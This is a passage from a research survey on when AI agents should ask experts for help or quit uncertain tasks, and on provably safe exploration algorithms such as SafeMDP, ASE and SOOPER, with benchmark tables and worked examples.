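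Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the test to 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. A novice that has mastered its training tasks must decide, at each step of an unfamiliar task, whether to act itself or let an expert act. It never interacts with the expert during training. To choose a decision rule in advance, Danesh and colleagues simulated the situation, using a weakened copy of the novice as the novice and the real novice as the expert. They scored more than 2,600 rules from 23 methods under several penalties for using the expert.

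No method was the best in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen frequency often beat more elaborate methods. Simple measures of the novice's confidence did better than a detector of unfamiliar inputs in ten environments. Rules trained on the test tasks with the expert present did substantially better in ten environments, so there are better moments to ask that current methods don't find. The experts were programs, so the study doesn't cover human tiredness and error.

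### Language-model agents

Agents built on language models can ask for help in plain words, but they too have difficulty knowing when to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five pieces of essential information in each. The agent could question a simulated person, who answered only questions about that information. The table shows percentages for the 150 database tasks.

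| Model | Tasks solved with full information | Tasks solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 |

On the software tasks, no model solved more than 9.4 per cent when it had to ask for missing information, although all of them solved at least 67 per cent with full information. The tests included only tasks that models could hardly ever solve by guessing, so the difference would be smaller in everyday work. Most of the missing information became apparent only as the agent worked. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but not explore the databases, it asked for 11 per cent of the missing information, compared with 61 per cent when it could explore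 them.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model with a reward for asking relevant questions that covered the gaps. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) treats a human expert as a tool that an agent learns to call. It reports a 32 per cent increase in success on tasks of normal difficulty and nearly 70 per cent on very difficult ones. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), the agent learns when to consult a stronger model.

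When nobody is available to ask, an agent can still stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions and risky tools, such as bank accounts and door locks. Another language model scored each run for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling the agents that they could quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. Telling them that they must quit if they could not rule out harm, or needed more information to act safely, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

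Individual models varied widely around these averages. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 per cent of the tasks under the stricter instruction, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. Its helpfulness stayed at about 1.0, apparently because it mostly quit tasks that it would have handled badly. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the same instruction.

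## Can an agent explore and still stay where it knows it is safe?

An agent that cannot ask for help can still explore without trying every action, by being pessimistic about safety and optimistic about reward. It rules out any action that might be dangerous in the worst case consistent with its data, then seeks reward or information among the remaining actions, much as R-max does. It needs some reliable knowledge before its first step, and the main designs differ in what that knowledge is.

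### Going only as far as the way back

A careful skier stays off a slope that leads into a valley with no lift. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turned this kind of caution into a constraint. The agent leaves a home state and explores until someone recalls it at a random moment, when it switches to a return policy. It may use an exploration policy only if some return policy satisfies

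(probability of getting home after the recall, averaged over the agent's beliefs about the world) ≥ δ,

where the designer chooses δ. (Here δ is a probability of success, not of failure.) Within this limit, the agent can use any exploration method that gives a bonus for unfamiliar state-action pairs.

The agent must use the same return policy in every world it considers possible. Suppose a cave has two passages, one that leads home and one that ends in a fatal drop, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A way home exists in either case, but any policy takes the wrong passage half the time, so entering the cave is safe only at level 0.5.

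Moldovan and Abbeel prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy meets the constraint. Their proof turns a logic problem, 3-SAT, into a map. The way home leads through a row of gates, and the agent can pass a gate if at least one of three yes-or-no conditions holds. The gates share the variables behind these conditions, and the agent doesn't know their values. It has some chance of getting home only if one setting of the variables opens every gate. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for deciding whether such a setting exists.

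Their algorithm therefore enforces a stricter constraint that is easier to compute. It replaces the possible worlds with one average world and subtracts a penalty wherever they disagree. Suppose the pit behind the closed door has a ladder with probability 0.8. In the average world, each attempt to climb out succeeds with probability 0.8, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get out, although its true chance is only 0.8. The penalty is 0.32 per attempt, and the agent needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the estimate falls to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. This underestimate is safe, but an agent with δ = 0.7 would refuse a trip that the exact constraint allows.

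The original door has no way back, so at any strict safety level the agent never opens it, even if the better room is certain to be there.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the algorithm on height maps of a two-kilometre by one-kilometre area of Mars. The simulated rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, and it could measure heights from a distance. After 15,000 steps, they measured how much the rover had reduced uncertainty about the terrain.

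| Safety level δ | Uncertainty removed (entropy) | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the average world without the penalty did just as badly, even with δ = 0.98.

### A safe set that grows outward

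*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents SafeMDP, an algorithm that starts from a small set of states that the designer knows to be safe. The algorithm is told where every action leads, but not the safety value of each state, a number that must not fall below a threshold h. It assumes that similar states have similar values, with the value changing by at most L per unit of distance.

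1. From its noisy readings so far, the agent computes a lower and an upper limit for the safety value of each state.
2. It certifies a state s if some state s′ in its safe set satisfies (lower limit of s′) − L × (distance from s′ to s) ≥ h.
3. It adds a certified state to the safe set only if it can step there from the safe set and get back through certified states.
4. It lists the safe states where a reading as high as the upper limit would certify something new.
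5. It walks to the most uncertain state on this list by the shortest safe path, takes a reading and starts again. It stops when the list is empty or its intervals are narrow enough.

The agent is pessimistic when it decides where it may go (step 2) and optimistic when it decides what is worth measuring (step 4). With high probability it never enters a state below the threshold. After a finite number of readings, it has found every state that any equally cautious explorer could certify with readings of a given accuracy. The proof also requires a known bound on how irregular the safety function is.

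In a test on another Mars map, a simulated rover had to explore a 120 by 70 metre area next to a crater it could not leave. SafeMDP covered more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without an unsafe step. A version without the return check soon got stuck, and a version without the safety check crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe climb.

These runs used narrower intervals than the theorem requires. The width of the intervals depends on a factor β, which the theorem sets to at least 300γₜ ln³(t/δ), where γₜ is the most information that t readings can give and δ is again a failure probability. For t = 525 and δ = 0.05, this is about 238,000 × γₜ, which would make the intervals hundreds of times wider than with the β = 2 that Turchetta and colleagues used. They chose the smaller value to show that a less cautious agent can be safe in practice.

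### A corridor with a weak floor

Suppose an agent explores a corridor of eight cells, starting in cell 1, which is known to be safe. The safety value of a cell is the spare strength of its floor, and the agent falls through if the value is below 0. The designer knows that the value changes by at most 1 between neighbouring cells and that each reading of it is accurate to within 0.2.

| Cell | Reading | Lower limit | Farthest cell it certifies |
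|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 5 |

The first reading implies that cell 2 has a value of at least 1.3 and cell 3 at least 0.3, while cell 4 could be as low as −0.7. The agent can therefore walk to cell 3 without another reading. It continues this way to cell 5, where the lower limit is 0.7, so cell 6 could be at −0.3. The upper limit at cell 5 is 1.1, and a value that high would certify cell 6 as safe, so another reading is worth taking. If the errors are random, more readings narrow the interval around 0.9. Once the upper limit drops below 1, cell 6 can no longer be certified and the agent stops for good.

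Suppose cells 6, 7 and 8 really have values of 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4, so the whole corridor is safe. Cell 8 gives a reward of 1 per step, a job in cell 3 gives 0.3, and γ = 0.9. From cell 3, walking to cell 8 takes five moves and is worth 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.9, while the job is worth 3. The agent loses 2.9, and further exploration on its side of the gap can't reduce this loss. If a mentor vouched for cells 6 and 7, the agent could cross, because its own reading in cell 7 would certify cell 8.

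The guarantees don't include this loss, since they compare the agent only with policies that safe exploration can discover. The theorem in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) covers only the policies that a continuous path of safe policies connects to the starting set. Some safe policies lie outside this group, and an agent could discover them only by trying policies that might be unsafe.

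The result also depends on the limit L that the designer sets. If L is 2 instead of 1, the agent stops at cell 3. If L is 0.5, the agent certifies cells 6, 7 and 8 in turn and collects the reward. But it would also have stepped into cell 6 if the value there had been −0.1, which the true limit allows.

### Practising on a low rope

SafeMDP cannot handle actions with uncertain results. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) consider an agent that knows the rewards, including negative rewards for danger, but has to learn the transition probabilities. On a tightrope, for example, the agent knows that hitting the ground is bad, but not which steps lead there.

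A tightrope walker can learn this on a rope a few feet up before crossing between two towers. The designer gives the agent a similar table of analogies. For any two state-action pairs, the table matches each next state of one with a next state of the other, and gives a limit Δ on the total difference between their probabilities. If Δ = 0, each try on the low rope counts as a try on the high one. (The earlier typed-terrain learner pools its data from all carpeted cells in much the same way.)

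Their algorithm, ASE (Analogous Safe-state Exploration), starts with a safe set in which the agent can move around freely.

1. The agent plans for the most reward under the most favourable model that fits its data, and lists the pairs it would expect to visit.
2. If all of them are in the safe set, it follows the plan.
3. Otherwise, it finds the pairs just outside the safe set that the plan needs. It then practises on pairs inside the set that are analogous to these or to the way back from them.
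4. It adds a pair to the safe set once it knows every state the pair can lead to and has a safe way back from each.

Step 4 requires the agent to rule out rare accidents, so the designer must supply a lower bound τ on the probability of any possible transition. If τ is 0.3, the chance of not seeing a possible transition in 13 tries is below 1 per cent. If τ is 0.001, the same confidence takes about 4,600 tries. The analogies must also be close enough that, for every pair on some safe way back, the current safe set contains an analogous pair with Δ of at most τ/4.

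With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action and takes only polynomially many poor steps, meaning steps where it does worse than the best policy that always keeps a safe way back to the starting set. That policy cannot enter a good region without an exit, like the better room behind the door. With ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the bound is about 10¹⁰ poor steps, again without constants, compared with 2 × 10⁸ for R-max. Roderick and colleagues did not try to make the bound tight.

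The algorithm was tested on a grid of five islands separated by dangerous cells, where the agent slipped sideways on 60 per cent of its moves, and on a simple platform game. The table gives the average number of times each agent reached an unsafe state. All the agents could use the analogies.

| Agent | Islands | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
| Greedy with occasional random actions | 915 | 768 |
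| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| ASE | 0 | 0 |

R-max and the randomising agent also reached no unsafe states when Roderick and colleagues confined them to the certified safe set, but they took many more poor steps than ASE. In the platform game, for example, the first platform has stretches of sand, ice and concrete, and only a jump from concrete clears the next gap. ASE practised mainly at the concrete end because its optimistic plan led there, while the confined R-max spent steps trying out the whole platform. The analogies were accurate in both test environments, so these tests do not show how ASE behaves when an analogy is misleading.

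### Weaker assumptions about safety

Algorithms like SafeMDP need a bound on how irregular the safety function can be, and the designer usually has to guess it. According to *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), a bound that is too low can lead to unsafe experiments, and one that is too high can end exploration early. The paper's method estimates the bound from data and no longer needs a separate limit L. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) instead bases safety only on a known L and a limit on the noise, as in the corridor. An engineer may be able to derive L from physics or a detailed simulation. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends this to several safety requirements, each with its own limit. In all three papers, the learner chooses settings for a controller and can try any certified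 setting next without having to travel to it.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) returns to MDPs and also assumes only a known L, plus known transitions and a safe seed. Its agent first expands its safe set, then values each state in that set at the upper limit of its estimated reward. It estimates safety and reward by averaging nearby readings. Each new reading takes a fixed amount of computation, while a Gaussian process, the usual method, needs about eight times as much computation when the data double.

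They compared their agent with an earlier algorithm, SNO-MDP, on a map of Martian terrain. Their agent finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, while SNO-MDP took 10.73. It had no safety violations, while SNO-MDP had one, and it ended with an average reward of 0.98, compared with 0.57. They also report that it certified 1,979 states, compared with 674, but the map they describe has only 1,600 cells, so the higher count needs explaining.

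Averaging over neighbours limits the accuracy of the estimates, so the guarantee on reward is loose. With the settings used (L = 0.08, neighbours one cell away, γ = 0.99), the bound on the loss cannot go below 2 × 0.08/0.01 = 16. For comparison, the largest possible value is 100 if rewards are at most 1.

### Unknown dynamics and real robots

A robot often does not know exactly where its actions will take it. Prajapat and colleagues keep a set of plausible models of the robot's motion. The robot follows only plans that stay within the constraints and end in a known safe region under every model in the set. Among these plans, it picks one that reaches an informative state under at least one model. If it gets there, it learns from that state, and if it ends up somewhere else, it learns about its motion from the discrepancy. The robot learns without resets, and they prove that it comes close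 to the best connected safe policy in finite time. They tested the method on car racing and drone navigation.

Checking every plausible model exactly is usually impossible. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws a finite number of models at random and requires the policy to be safe in each of them. The policy is then also safe in the real world if at least one sampled model is close enough to the real one. The number of samples given by their formula grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With illustrative values for the other terms, four variables require about 490,000 samples and twelve require about 10¹⁶. They report that far fewer are enough in practice, and that the method learned safely on a physical robot.

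Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, replace the safe seed with a cautious policy that is safe under every plausible model. Their algorithm, SOOPER, gives each episode a budget for safety costs, such as hitting an obstacle. Before each action, the agent adds up the cost so far and a pessimistic estimate of what will follow if it takes the action and then hands over to the cautious policy. If the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4, it takes the action when the estimate is 5, and hands over immediately when it is 7. (This ignores discounting.)

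The agent plans its exploration in a learned model, with a reward bonus for uncertainty. A simulated run ends whenever the agent would have to hand control to the cautious policy, and the agent then receives the least that policy could still earn. It therefore learns to avoid handovers wherever it can safely do better.

Wendl and colleagues trained SOOPER directly on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with a controller running 60 times a second. The cautious policy came from a simulator. In five repetitions, SOOPER ended with about twice that policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout training. Its guarantee limits the average cost of an episode, so a single bad crash is still possible. The guarantee also assumes that the car returns to a starting position after each episode. Wendl and colleagues leave learning without these resets to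 future work.
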